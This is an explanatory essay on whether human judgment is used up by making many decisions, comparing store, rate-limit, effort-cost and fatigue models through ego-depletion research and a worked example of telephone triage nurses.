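# Whether human judgment is used up by making many decisions

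## What it would mean for judgment to run out

Decision fatigue is a proposed effect in which people make worse or simpler decisions after making many others. The idea is appealing because most people have felt dull after a day full of choices, and researchers have looked for the effect among judges, doctors, nurses and financial analysts. It matters for any job in which one person decides many cases in a row, such as parole requests, patients or, more recently, actions that an AI system proposes. If each decision uses up part of a fixed supply, people in these jobs need a daily cap on decisions. If the limit lies elsewhere, a cap may do little good, and an employer might do better to slow the work down or give people a stronger reason to care about each case. Psychologists have not settled which is true, partly because "limited resource" has several meanings and evidence for one is easily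 mistaken for evidence for another.

### A nurse on the telephone

Nurses on 1177 Direct, a Swedish national medical advice line, are a good example. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues studied them in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025). Callers may ask about any medical problem. The nurse listens, asks questions, and rates how urgently the caller needs to see someone in person, on five levels: wait, in a couple of days, within 24 hours, urgently, immediately. A nurse takes about 21 calls in a shift of six to eight hours. The median call lasts 6.6 minutes, and the gap between calls averages just under five minutes, part of which the nurse spends writing up the case. The nurse also gets half an hour for lunch and one or two shorter breaks.

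A written guideline can settle some of these ratings. But suppose a fifty-year-old caller has a tight chest, spent the weekend moving furniture, and sounds more embarrassed than frightened. No guideline covers exactly that combination, so the nurse has to use practical judgment to choose a level. Practical judgment is the ability to decide what to do in a particular case when no rule settles it.

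The classic account of something like this ability is Aristotle's discussion of practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In book VI, he distinguishes it from scientific knowledge, which concerns things that could not be otherwise, and from art, which aims at a product. Practical wisdom aims at acting well, so it requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Young people can excel at mathematics and still lack practical wisdom, because people learn particulars through experience, which takes years. In book II, Aristotle says that no precept covers particular cases, so people must work out what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. His practical wisdom is broader than a nurse's skill at rating calls, because it concerns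 the good life as a whole, and he thought nobody could have it without being good.

Book II also says that people become builders by building, and just by doing just acts. That passage concerns moral virtue, so it doesn't show that judgment is simply a habit. Aristotle traced intellectual virtue mainly to teaching, which needs experience and time. Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that good habits give a person the right ends, while experience lets the person recognize those ends in a concrete situation and find means that work. Other scholars, including John McDowell, see habituation itself as the source of practical wisdom. On either reading, exercising judgment improves it, so a nurse who has handled twenty thousand calls should rate them better than one who has handled two hundred.

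If Aristotle was even roughly right, making decisions does not use up the skill of judgment. But a nurse might run short of the attention and effort needed to apply that skill to a particular call. Similarly, a weightlifter gets stronger over a year of training even though each session leaves him temporarily weaker. Evidence that experienced people judge well therefore doesn't show whether they still do so at the end of a shift.

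A decision also doesn't always improve with more effort. Smith (2003), in *Resource Allocation Theory*, explains a distinction that Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow drew in 1975. Performance is resource-limited as long as more effort would improve it, and data-limited once more effort no longer helps. When a caller cannot describe the pain, a fresh nurse and a tired one may do equally badly. Other calls are so plain that both nurses will get them right. Any harm from a long run of decisions should show mainly in calls between these extremes, where another question or another minute of thought would have changed the rating.

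### Four kinds of limit

Talk of limited mental capacity draws heavily on the computers of the 1960s and 1970s, as Sanders (1997) notes in *A summary of resource theories from a behavorial perspective*. The phrase "limited capacity" is ambiguous, as a laptop shows. Its battery may be flat, its processor may be slow, electricity may be expensive, or the machine may be hot, and each of these conditions has a counterpart in the nurse.

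A *store* is a finite quantity that each decision reduces and that rest refills. After *n* calls and *t* minutes of rest, what remains is

S = S₀ − c·n + r·t

where S₀ is the full store, c is the cost of a call, r is the speed of refilling, and S can never exceed S₀. Ratings stay good while S is ample and get worse as it nears zero. A chart of the nurse's day would show a good morning, a slide, a partial recovery after lunch and another slide. Muraven and Baumeister (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Depletion of Limited Resources*, proposed a store of this kind for self-control. Psychologists call the drop in self-control that should follow ego depletion.

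A *rate limit* is a ceiling on how many decisions a person can make well per hour, however rested:

quality = f(calls per hour)

If judgment is limited by pace, its quality stays constant until decisions come faster than a person can handle, and then it falls. The number of earlier decisions makes no difference. The nurse's ratings would be poor in a nine o'clock rush and good in a quiet hour at the end of the shift. Aristotle had a version of this idea, in that he counted right timing as part of deliberating well and repeated the saying that one should deliberate slowly and act quickly on the result.

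The limit may instead be a *price that rises*. Effort cost is how much a person must gain from thinking hard before it seems worth doing. The nurse thinks hard about a call only if

expected gain > k

and k goes up as the work goes on. The nurse could still think as well as in the morning, but does so less often. On the chart, the calls that seem routine get worse first, and the ones that seem dangerous hold up. Andersson and colleagues built their predictions on a model of this sort, from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the mental cost of getting it. When information becomes dearer, a person gathers less of it and leans more on prior beliefs. A nurse would drift toward whatever rating they usually give.

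Finally, there may be a *bodily state* that builds up with work and recovers with rest:

new F = old F + α·effort − δ·rest

with F for fatigue, and α and δ for how fast a given person tires and recovers. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, fitted a model like this to people who chose, 216 times over, between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle for six to ten. The best-fitting version needed a second component, which rose with work and which resting during the task did not bring down. The chart for such a person is a sawtooth that drifts upward. Squeezing a handle is a long way from rating a chest pain, so the study is evidence for the form of the model and not for its truth about decisions.

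These accounts can overlap. In the model from Müller and colleagues, both components of fatigue are bodily states that affect behavior by making effort seem less worthwhile. The store and bodily-state accounts overlap even more. If F is defined as S₀ − S, the amount missing from the store, their formulas are identical. A record of good and bad ratings then can't show whether a supply is draining or a by-product is accumulating, and telling them apart requires finding one or the other in the body. After more than a century of research, the field has no unified theory of mental fatigue, the tiredness and unwillingness to continue that follow long mental work of any kind. *A New Method for Inducing Mental Fatigue* (2025) lists resource depletion, waste disposal and motivational control among the current theories.

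### What follows if there is a store

A store in the strict sense has four consequences, and they are what would justify saying that judgment gets "used up."

If making decisions uses up judgment, the quality of a person's decisions should fall as they make more of them. A nurse who answers the phone at two in the afternoon after twenty-five calls should do worse than a nurse who answers at the same hour after four.

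The loss should also impair unrelated tasks that draw on the same store. A nurse who has spent the day rating calls should find it harder to keep to a diet that evening. Tasks that don't draw on the store should be unaffected. Muraven and Baumeister accepted this for their own theory, in which behavior that requires no self-control neither uses up the strength nor depends on it.

Only refilling should bring recovery. A bonus or an unusually interesting caller puts nothing back.

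Once the store is empty, performance should fail even when the stakes are high, so the nurse would misjudge the heart attack as well as the sprained ankle.

The rival accounts share some of these consequences and reject others.

| | Store | Rate limit | Rising price | Bodily state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline with more decisions at a steady pace | Yes | No | Yes, if the price keeps rising | Yes, in proportion to effort |
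| Spill-over to unrelated tasks | Yes, if they share the store | Only between simultaneous tasks | Yes, unless the new task seems worth the effort | Yes, if they strain the same system |
| Recovery only through rest | Yes | No, a slower pace is enough | No, a reward or a change of task can help | Largely |
| Failure at high stakes | Yes, once empty | Yes, above the ceiling | No, if the gain is large enough | Only if the state impairs thinking itself |

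Decline over a shift, the finding people most often cite for decision fatigue, is weak evidence that decisions use up a store of judgment, because growing reluctance to make an effort or a bodily state would also produce it. Performance when the stakes are high is a much better way to distinguish a depleted store from reluctance. If a tired nurse does as well as a fresh one whenever a life is at risk, the tired nurse's judgment has not run out.

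That test has lost some of its force because defenders of the store have revised the theory. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) suggest that people cut back well before the store is empty, when they are using it faster than they could sustain, and that they can draw further on it when demands are exceptionally high or the task has priority. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) likewise stresses conservation over exhaustion, and extends the theory from self-control to decision making. On this version, a tired nurse who still performs well when it matters is no longer evidence against the store. Baumeister and colleagues (2018) still maintain that energy, which effort consumes, is different from motivation, the desire to act. In practice, though, a nurse who is saving energy and a nurse who lacks motivation will give the same ratings, and nobody has a way to measure the energy.

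Lurquin and Miyake (2017), in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, conclude that the revised theory is flexible enough to fit any data. They argue that to make a store testable, its defenders must show independently that two tasks draw on it, and must specify how fast each task drains it and how low it has to get before performance suffers. Researchers have often picked a task because it had a depleting effect in an earlier study, which is circular. One experiment used three-digit multiplication as the draining task, while another used it as the undemanding comparison task. *After a pair of self-control-intensive tasks, sucrose swishing improves subsequent working memory* points out that if people do well after two demanding tasks, a defender of the store can always reply that a third would have emptied it. The paper adds that a loosely specified theory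 of motivation has the same fault.

Navon (1984) made this complaint before the current dispute, arguing in *Resources* that many effects psychologists took as signs of a limited resource are equally likely without one. *Imagine No Resources* (2026) shows that models with unlimited capacity can also reproduce the effects of mental load on performance. Neither argument proves that no store exists, and a store theory need not be vague. In research on memory, Popov (2021) describes a mathematical model of a resource that depletes and recovers, precise enough for data to refute it. A theory of a store for decisions would need the same precision. Until it has that, the strict version is more useful to test because it makes a definite claim.

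### Change and worsening

A researcher can look at five main things to find out whether the nurse gets worse, but none is sufficient alone.

Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it needs a standard of correctness, such as a later diagnosis or the verdict of a panel of doctors, which large sets of work records often lack. Andersson and colleagues used the urgency rating itself as their main outcome, which shows what the nurse decided but not whether the decision was right. Consistency, meaning whether the same nurse gives the same case the same rating twice, can be measured without a standard of correctness, but a nurse can be consistent and still be wrong.

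Speed is easy to record but hard to interpret. Andersson and colleagues point out that a tired nurse might finish calls faster by asking fewer questions, or might take longer because each question requires more effort.

Researchers now often measure how much people rely on defaults, based on the idea that tired people simplify. Andersson and colleagues define a nurse's personal default as the rating that nurse most often gives to the same type of call, such as chest pain, excluding the call under study. More default ratings late in a shift would suggest that nurses were thinking less about each call, but would not show that their ratings were worse. A default based on thousands of earlier calls is part of what Aristotle meant by experience, and it may well be the best answer in an ordinary case.

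Researchers measure felt tiredness by asking people to rate it, as Müller and colleagues did on a scale from 0 to 10. People can feel tired and still perform well, or perform poorly without feeling tired. *Operational drift*, a critique of research on whether nature restores attention, argues that the short, easy tasks in many experiments produce boredom, which is a lapse of motivation and leaves the ability to think intact.

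The difference between a change in decisions and a decline in their quality matters throughout the literature. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) defines decision fatigue as a deterioration in quality, yet the evidence it collects from 23 studies includes the number of diagnostic tests that physicians ordered in the first and last hours of a shift, and the size of the bail that two judges set earlier and later in the day. Lower bail in the afternoon is a decline in quality only if the morning amounts were closer to right. Suppose our nurse gives more urgent ratings after lunch. The nurse may be choosing the safe option to save thought. Or they may tell sick callers from well ones as accurately as before, but want less evidence before sending someone in. Or the afternoon's callers may be sicker, in which case the nurse has not changed.

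### Reading the numbers

Three statistical terms recur in the research on these questions.

Effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve and tiredness has an effect of d = 0.2, a randomly chosen tired person will do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 56 times in 100, where chance would give 50. At d = 0.62, which Lurquin and Miyake call moderate, the figure is about 67. For the nurses, Andersson and colleagues translate d = 0.20 into a difference of ten percentage points, such as making a particular choice in 50 calls out of 100 when tired instead of 40 when fresh. A difference of that size could matter a great deal to the callers, even though statisticians call the effect small.

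A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. It can support the absence of an effect, whereas a conventional significance test can only fail to find one. Andersson and colleagues required a factor above 10 to call the evidence conclusive. A reader who initially thought an effect and no effect were equally likely should put the chance of no effect at about 91% after seeing a factor of 10 in its favor. A reader who firmly believed in decision fatigue should change their odds by the same factor, but will end up less sure that there is no effect. The factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed under the alternative hypothesis.

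In a preregistered study, researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. This matters more for decision fatigue than for many topics because a researcher can explain almost any result as fatigue after the fact, whether it is more tests or fewer, longer calls or shorter, harsher rulings or milder ones. Suppose someone examines five outcomes and has four ways of deciding which calls count as taken while tired. If each of the twenty resulting tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive when there is no effect at all is 64%. Andersson and colleagues guarded against this by writing down even the trivial choices beforehand. They counted a pause between calls as a break if it lasted between 8 and 40 minutes. They acknowledged that 7 or 9 would have done as well as 8, but fixing the number in advance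 kept them from picking whichever one gave a result.

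## The view that decisions use up a store of mental energy

The idea of a store came from research on self-control, and psychologists extended it to decisions about a decade later. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister had spent about a year reading studies of self-control when, as he recalls in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he noticed that self-control seemed to get worse with continued use. Navy personnel couldn't watch a sonar screen indefinitely, even though a missed submarine might kill them, and people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. He suspected that self-control runs on some kind of energy, and he and his students developed this idea into a theory called the strength model.

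### Radishes, cookies and the muscle

*Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* (1998), by Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice, reported the best-known experiment. Sixty-seven students skipped a meal and came to a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone, some could eat the cookies, and a third group saw no food. Everyone then worked on tracing puzzles that had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the cookie eaters after 19 and the third group after 21. The researchers concluded that resisting the cookies had used up something the students needed for the puzzles. The radish eaters may also have quit sooner because having to eat radishes beside the cookies made them less willing to oblige the experimenter.

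Muraven, Tice and Baumeister (1998), in *Self-Control as Limited Resource*, found similar effects with other pairs of tasks. People who tried to control their feelings during an upsetting film had less physical stamina afterward, and people who suppressed forbidden thoughts gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams.

Both papers use the two-task method. One group does something that takes self-control, while a comparison group does something that takes less. Everyone then does a second, apparently unrelated task that also takes self-control. The first group should do worse on this task if both tasks draw on the same store, but better if self-control is a mental program that the first task switches on. Worse performance by the first group therefore counts against the program explanation, but much less against reluctance or ordinary tiredness, which could also carry over to the second task.

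Muraven compares self-control to a muscle, which tires after heavy use but grows stronger with regular training. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, cite training studies in support. In one, people who had practiced better posture later held a handgrip longer. In another, two weeks of avoiding sweets or doing minor physical exercises doubled people's success at quitting smoking. These results are weak evidence for a store of mental energy, because training may simply teach people that they can keep going longer than they had assumed, a possibility Baumeister and Vohs themselves raise.

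### From self-control to choice

Kathleen Vohs and her colleagues had long suspected that making decisions draws on the same supply of mental energy as self-control. According to Pacific Standard's *Being a Decider Takes Its Toll*, they began to investigate after a colleague described how she felt after the ordeal of setting up a wedding registry. The evidence at that point was mixed. In one of the 1998 experiments, people who believed they had freely chosen to argue against their own views showed less self-control afterward, but the strain of contradicting themselves could have caused this. Moller, Deci and Ryan found in 2006 that people who freely picked their favorite option showed no loss.

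Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues argue in *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control* (2008) that choosing involves committing to a course of action as well as thinking. They suppose that committing takes energy of its own, much as a computer uses power to calculate a result and then more power to write it to disk. Their claim covers conscious choices between alternatives and excludes habit, so a nurse who rates a call out of routine should use little energy.

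In the first experiment by Vohs and colleagues, students made 292 choices, such as between a red T-shirt and a black one. They were then given twenty small cups of orange drink mixed with vinegar and paid a nickel for each ounce they drank. The other laboratory experiments paired different choices with different tests of self-control. The table gives the reported averages for seven of them.

| Choosers | Comparison group | Measure | Choosers' average | Comparison average |
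|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between products and between jobs | Rated products and jobs | Ounces of vinegar drink | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Same choices | Wrote opinions of advertisements | Ounces of vinegar drink | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Chose between products | Wrote opinions of advertisements | Seconds with an arm in ice water | 28 | 67 |
| Chose courses for their degree | Read and thought about the courses | Minutes of math practice, out of 15 | 8.4 | 11.4 |
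| Made 35 choices about a current course | Read the same material | Minutes on unsolvable puzzles | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Made choices about a current course | Read the same material | Minutes of multiplication practice, out of 30 | 14.7 | 17.8 |
| Chose the parts of a computer | Thought about the parts without choosing, or clicked on someone else's choices | Seconds on anagrams | 379 | 514 (thought), 571 (clicked) |

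The researchers also asked 58 shoppers at a mall in Salt Lake City to add three-digit numbers for as long as they were willing. Shoppers who reported making more decisions that day, and making them more carefully, got fewer sums right, even after accounting for how long they had been shopping. How tired they felt did not predict their scores. In a final experiment, students either spent 4 or 12 minutes choosing gifts for a wedding registry or thought about their route home. The researchers then played them a video that was mostly static and timed how long they took to report the problem. Twelve minutes of choosing made students slower to report it, whether or not they had expected to enjoy choosing. After four minutes, the effect depended on enjoyment.

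These results are striking, but the groups were small. The first six differences in the table, calculated from the published averages, range from about d = 0.7 to 1.4, well above what researchers usually call medium. With fifteen people per group, a difference must reach about d = 0.75 to be significant on a conventional test, so experiments of this size can detect only large effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. Groups of laboratories have since tried to reproduce ego depletion, with mixed results.

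The two experiments that bear most directly on decisions have further weaknesses. In the computer experiment, the researchers added 12 students after the first 52 produced an inconclusive result, which raises the chance of a false positive above the usual 5%. The registry experiment is the main laboratory evidence that more choices do more harm, but its analysis compared each amount of choosing only with none, not 12 minutes with 4. The students who chose for longer had also worked for longer.

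### Persistence or judgment

Most of these experiments measured how long people would put up with something unpleasant. Pulling an arm out of ice water after 28 seconds is not an error of judgment. Giving up early on an unsolvable puzzle may even be the better decision, as Vohs and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment on degree courses, the choosers practiced for three minutes less than the others but solved about as many problems. The multiplication experiment gives better evidence that ability declined, because the choosers made more errors per problem attempted. But multiplication has a rule for every step, so it doesn't test practical judgment.

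None of the 2008 experiments measured the quality of a later decision. To explain why a nurse misjudges her twentieth call, one also has to show that people with low self-control make worse choices. Scientific American describes an experiment that tested this with a decoy, an option so clearly inferior that it should not affect the choice between the others. People who had just had to ignore something interesting were more easily swayed by the decoy than people who had not. Researchers can identify this as an error without knowing which option anyone should prefer. But the first task in this experiment was controlling attention, whereas in the 2008 experiments it was making decisions, which reduced self-control. Together, the findings show decision fatigue only if both tasks use the same store of mental energy.

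Levav and colleagues (2010), whom Baumeister and Vohs cite, followed customers through a series of decisions as they configured a car or ordered a custom-made suit. The customers increasingly took the standard option as they went along. Their judgment may have declined, or they may have cared less about the later features.

The computer experiment also makes the theory harder to apply to judgment. Students who only weighed the options persisted almost as long as students who clicked on someone else's choices, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Only committing to a choice clearly reduced persistence. Most of what makes a nurse's rating good or bad happens before she commits to it, while she asks questions and weighs the answers. If Vohs and colleagues are right that committing is what uses up mental energy, this weighing uses little of it.

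Choices also seem to differ in how much energy they use. Baumeister and Vohs describe work by Choi and Fishbach (2011) in which making many choices depleted people when they chose in order to obtain something, but not when they chose only to express their tastes. Polman and Vohs found that people who put others first were depleted by choosing for others, while people who put themselves first were depleted by choosing for themselves. If so, a conscientious nurse would tire faster than an indifferent one on the same number of calls, and a cap based only on the number of calls would not account for the difference.

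### Sugar as the fuel

In 2007 Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues proposed that the energy is glucose, or blood sugar. If they were right, researchers could measure the store with a blood test. The team reported that blood glucose fell after people exerted self-control, and that people with low glucose did worse on tests of self-control. They also reported that a sugary drink restored the performance of people who had already exerted self-control, but a drink with diet sweetener did not.

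Baumeister and Vohs now think that the reported fall in blood glucose was probably wrong. In their own laboratories, glucose did not consistently drop after a short effort and sometimes rose. In one of their studies, it fell reliably only after several demanding tasks. They still maintain that low glucose is associated with poor self-control and that a dose of glucose counteracts ego depletion.

An energy shortage is unlikely in any case, because the amounts involved are small. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If rating calls raised this by 5% for a full eight-hour shift, the extra energy would be about 7 kilocalories, or less than half a teaspoon of sugar. Beedie and Lane objected in 2012 that the body has plenty of glucose in reserve even after severe exertion. Baumeister and Vohs accept this but point to brain scans in which frontal regions used more glucose during sustained mental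 work. Both can be true, since a brain region can use noticeably more glucose without much affecting the body's supply.

Experiments with mouth rinses further weakened the idea that glucose is the fuel for self-control. Molden and colleagues (2012) had people swish a glucose drink for five seconds and spit it out. Their self-control recovered at once, with no significant rise in blood glucose. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2013) also found that a glucose rinse worked and a diet sweetener did not. A little sugar can enter the blood through the mouth, but Baumeister and Vohs concede that it is presumably too little to refill a store. They suggest instead that the taste signals that more fuel is coming, so people no longer need to save what they have.

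### Saving what is left

This reply fits the revised strength model, in which people cut back while they still have energy left. Baumeister and Vohs call the older idea that the brain has run out of energy no longer tenable, though *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) still links self-control to glucose.

Baumeister and Vohs adopt a proposal by Evans, Boggero and Segerstrom to explain why people would conserve glucose when it is plentiful. The proposal draws on work by Noakes, who studied why muscles feel tired long before they are unable to work. Noakes proposed a "central governor," a mechanism that registers exertion and produces fatigue as a precaution. In their version for self-control, the governor cannot measure how much glucose the body has stored, so it relies on signs of recent use, such as the build-up of adenosine, a by-product of burning glucose. Baumeister and Vohs suggest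 that evolution favored caution because the immune system sometimes needs a lot of glucose at short notice, and early humans could not count on their next meal.

The evidence that people save mental energy comes mainly from experiments with a third task. Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley (2006) found that people who had already exerted themselves did worse on a second task if they expected another demanding one to follow. The worse they did on the second task, the better they did on the third, which suggests they had held something back. Graham, Bray and Ginis (2014) tested the same idea with physical exercise. Their participants also held back, and said they meant to, but did no better on the third task than people who had not known it was coming. So there is reasonable evidence that people pace themselves, but conflicting evidence on whether this leaves them with more energy for later tasks.

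The revision also allows for tired people to perform well when they have a strong reason to. In *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure*, Muraven and Slessareva report experiments in which depleted people performed better when they believed that their effort would help others or themselves. Baumeister adds that people who respond to such an incentive are "extra depleted" afterward. On this view, a tired nurse who gave full attention to a possible heart attack would do worse on the next few calls.

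### Whether a partly used store differs from a rising price

Once people save energy instead of running out, the store begins to look like the rising effort cost described earlier, in which a nurse thinks hard about a call only if the expected gain exceeds a price k. Let U be the amount she has used and not yet replaced, or S₀ − S. In the revised theory she becomes more sparing as U grows, so she thinks hard only if

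expected gain > h(U)

where h rises with U. If k also rises with work and falls with rest, one can set k equal to h(U), and the two theories make the same predictions about every call. The central governor makes the overlap worse. Since the governor does not know how much fuel remains, the nurse's behavior depends on an estimate of recent use, and the size of the actual store drops out of the prediction.

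Baumeister and Vohs think the idea of a store is still needed. They ask why anyone would ration an unlimited resource. But a resource can be limited without being used up. A nurse can attend to only one caller at a time, however few she has spoken to that day, and that is reason enough to be selective.

Proponents of this view also cite several studies in which a demanding first task made people perform worse on a second without reducing their stated motivation to do well. This is evidence against the claim that people simply stop caring, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that further effort becomes harder to justify, because that can happen even when someone wants to do well as much as before.

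Baumeister and Vohs have a stronger objection to one theory of effort. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues proposed in 2013 that effort feels unpleasant because it keeps people from something better they could be doing. Baumeister and Vohs ask why stifling one's anger in an argument should make an evening of study less worthwhile, when the alternatives to studying are the same as before. This carry-over is hard to explain if the unpleasantness of effort depends only on the alternatives, but a theory in which it also rises with effort already made can explain it and also predicts the extra depletion after an incentive.

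If decisions use up a store of mental energy, a person who has emptied it should fail however large the reward. Baumeister and Vohs cite experiments on severe depletion, in which remedies that work after one demanding task stop working after several. For example, persuading people that their willpower is unlimited can remove the effect of a single task. After four tasks, that belief no longer helped, and on one measure the people who held it did worse than those who thought willpower was limited.

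This is the best evidence that the revised theory makes a distinct prediction, but the same result would occur if tiredness only made the task take more effort, and the belief, or whatever else the researchers offered, was not worth that effort. An experiment could separate the two explanations by tiring people severely and then raising the reward in steps. Performance that stayed poor at every step would suggest an empty store, though a bodily state that impaired thinking could have the same effect. Performance that improved as the reward grew would suggest that people had been able to do the task but had not found it worth the effort. Baumeister and Vohs doubt that people ever use up the resource entirely. If they are right, even an exhausted nurse would have some left, and the two theories would differ only about a state she never reaches.

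## The view that people stop trying because effort costs more

A nurse whose ratings get worse late in a shift may still be able to judge calls as well as she did in the morning. Several groups of psychologists and neuroscientists think that people in her position think less carefully because it no longer seems worth the effort. Under the rule introduced earlier, she thinks hard about a call only if the expected gain is greater than k, so she does this less often if k rises or the gain shrinks. The groups disagree about which of these happens and why.

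### Better alternatives, weaker motives, dearer effort

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) explain the feeling of effort by what else a person could be doing. A person can do only a few demanding things at once, so while the nurse is questioning a caller about chest pain, she can't also plan her holiday. The opportunity cost of the call is the value of the best other use of her mind. Kurzban and colleagues, quoted in *When do we experience effort?*, define the feeling of effort as a conscious measurement of the costs of continuing a task, "especially the opportunity cost." Because the feeling is unpleasant, people move on to something better. On this account, k is the value of the best alternative, and it can rise merely because a colleague has started telling a good story.

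Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, proposed that people do worse on the second of two self-control tasks because exerting self-control temporarily shifts their motivation and attention. People want less to restrain themselves and more to enjoy themselves. They also notice fewer signs that they need to be careful and more signs of something rewarding. A nurse in this condition cares less about choosing exactly the right rating, which lowers the expected gain but does not change k. She may also miss the hesitation in a caller's voice, so that the call seems routine and she sees no reason to think harder. The shift in attention could therefore produce bad ratings from a nurse who still wants to do well. Inzlicht and Schmeichel acknowledged that parts of their model lacked evidence, and offered it partly as a plan for research.

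Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, put the gains and the costs into one equation. By control they mean the mental processes that keep a person on a goal in spite of distraction or habit. In the Stroop task, for example, people see a word such as GREEN printed in red and have to name the color of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the color takes control. A person has to choose what to control and how intensely, and each option is worth

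value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of control

The probabilities depend on the option and the person's current state, and the cost rises with intensity. The value of an outcome includes what the person can do afterward, discounted for delay. People choose the option with the highest total.

Some invented figures for a single call show how this works.

| Effort on the call | Chance of a right rating | Cost when fresh | Cost when tired |
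|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Full | 90% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If a right rating is worth 1, a fresh nurse does best with moderate effort, which is worth 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 for little effort and 0.65 for full effort. When she is tired, moderate effort is worth only 0.50, so little effort is best. But if the caller may be having a heart attack and a right rating is worth 5, even the tired nurse does best with full effort, which is worth 3.75, compared with 3.70 for moderate effort and 3.00 for little effort.

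The equation doesn't explain why her costs tripled. Shenhav and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid tasks that demand control, and will give up some reward to do so. That shows that effort has a cost, but not that the cost grows over a day. They also propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, does the calculation. In line with this, Kouneiher and colleagues (2009) found that activity there rose with both the reward on offer and the difficulty of the task, but this too is evidence about differences between tasks, not about hours worked. The equation is also compatible with a limited store of energy, because a person's current state could include a shrinking supply that makes control cost more.

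### When it is rational to rest

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* that a theory based on opportunity cost must specify the alternative activities and explain why fatigue grows with time. The general idea that people have something better to do meets neither requirement.

Agrawal and colleagues propose that a resting brain does useful work. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, fire in sequences that match routes through the maze, much faster than the rat could run them. Agrawal and colleagues treat this replay as a way of learning more from past experience, just as a chess player who knows all the rules can still improve by thinking through positions. They suggest that people feel fatigue when rest is more useful than carrying on. They explain boredom as a sign of the value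 of exploring something new in the outside world.

In their model, the benefit B of replaying an experience is the improvement it would bring to a choice, multiplied by how often the person expects to face that choice again. But replay takes time, which delays other rewards. A person should rest if

γ^τ · B > (1 − γ^τ) · V

where V is the value of carrying on, γ is the discount for waiting as long as one action takes, and τ is the time a replay takes compared with an action. Agrawal and colleagues give 0.04 as one estimate of τ, based on rats. If γ is 0.9, a replay is worthwhile whenever its benefit is more than about 0.4% of V. Short rests are cheap on these figures, so it makes sense to take them while there is still much to learn.

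Agrawal and colleagues simulated an agent finding its way to a reward on a grid. It replayed nothing on the first attempt, when it had no experience to learn from. It then replayed a great deal, and stopped once it knew the route well. It replayed less on an easier grid, which is how they explain why hard tasks are more tiring. If they are right, the nurse should tire mainly from calls that leave her with something to work out. Twenty routine calls might tire her less than five strange ones, and a novice should tire faster than a veteran on the same calls. We would expect neither difference if every call drained the same amount from a store.

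Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments by Helton and Russell (2015), in which people watched for rare signals and then rested, did another task, or kept watching. Afterward, those who had rested did best and those who had kept watching did worst. Another task helped more when it had less in common with the watching. Agrawal and colleagues reason that a similar task occupies the mental processes needed for replay. Someone who believes in a depletable store could equally reason that a similar task drains it, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

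A six-hour experiment by Blain and colleagues (2016) separates reluctance from inability more clearly. One group did hard memory and task-switching exercises, while another did easy versions. Every half hour, both groups chose between rewards at different delays. The hard-task group's choices became steadily more impulsive, but their performance on the exercises held up. Replay does not obviously explain this result. The model predicts that fatigue fades as people master a task, so either people were still learning from the exercises after several hours or they were tired for some other reason.

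### A nurse who pays for information

Andersson and colleagues derived their predictions about nurses from rational inattention, a theory that gives the mental effort of acquiring information a specific mathematical form. A simplified version with two ratings, urgent and not urgent, is easy to calculate.

Suppose one call in five is urgent. A right rating is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each unit of information has price c. Let e = exp(1/c). Under the nurse's best plan, each of the two ratings is right with probability e/(1+e). The urgent calls that she rates urgent and the ones she misses must add up to 20% of all calls. If s is the share of all calls that she rates urgent, then

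s · e/(1+e) + (1 − s) · 1/(1+e) = 0.2

and so

s = (0.2(1+e) − 1)/(e − 1)

If this comes out negative, she does best to ask nothing and rate every call not urgent.

| Price c | All calls rated urgent | Urgent calls caught | Non-urgent calls rated urgent | All ratings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 93% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 10.6% | 47% | 1.6% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 6.0% | 25% | 1.2% | 84% |
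| 0.70 | 1.1% | 4% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Above 0.72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The nurse gives up at a fairly low value of c because she can be right 80% of the time without listening to anyone, so even perfect information would add only 0.2 to the value of a call. Finding out for certain whether a call is urgent takes about half a unit of information. The effort subtracts 0.125 from the call's value when c is 0.25, and 0.25 when c is 0.5. At the higher c, the effort outweighs the gain from certainty, so she asks a few questions and stops.

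When the price of effort doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of correct ratings drops by ten percentage points, but the share of urgent calls that the nurse catches halves. A supervisor who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the second change.

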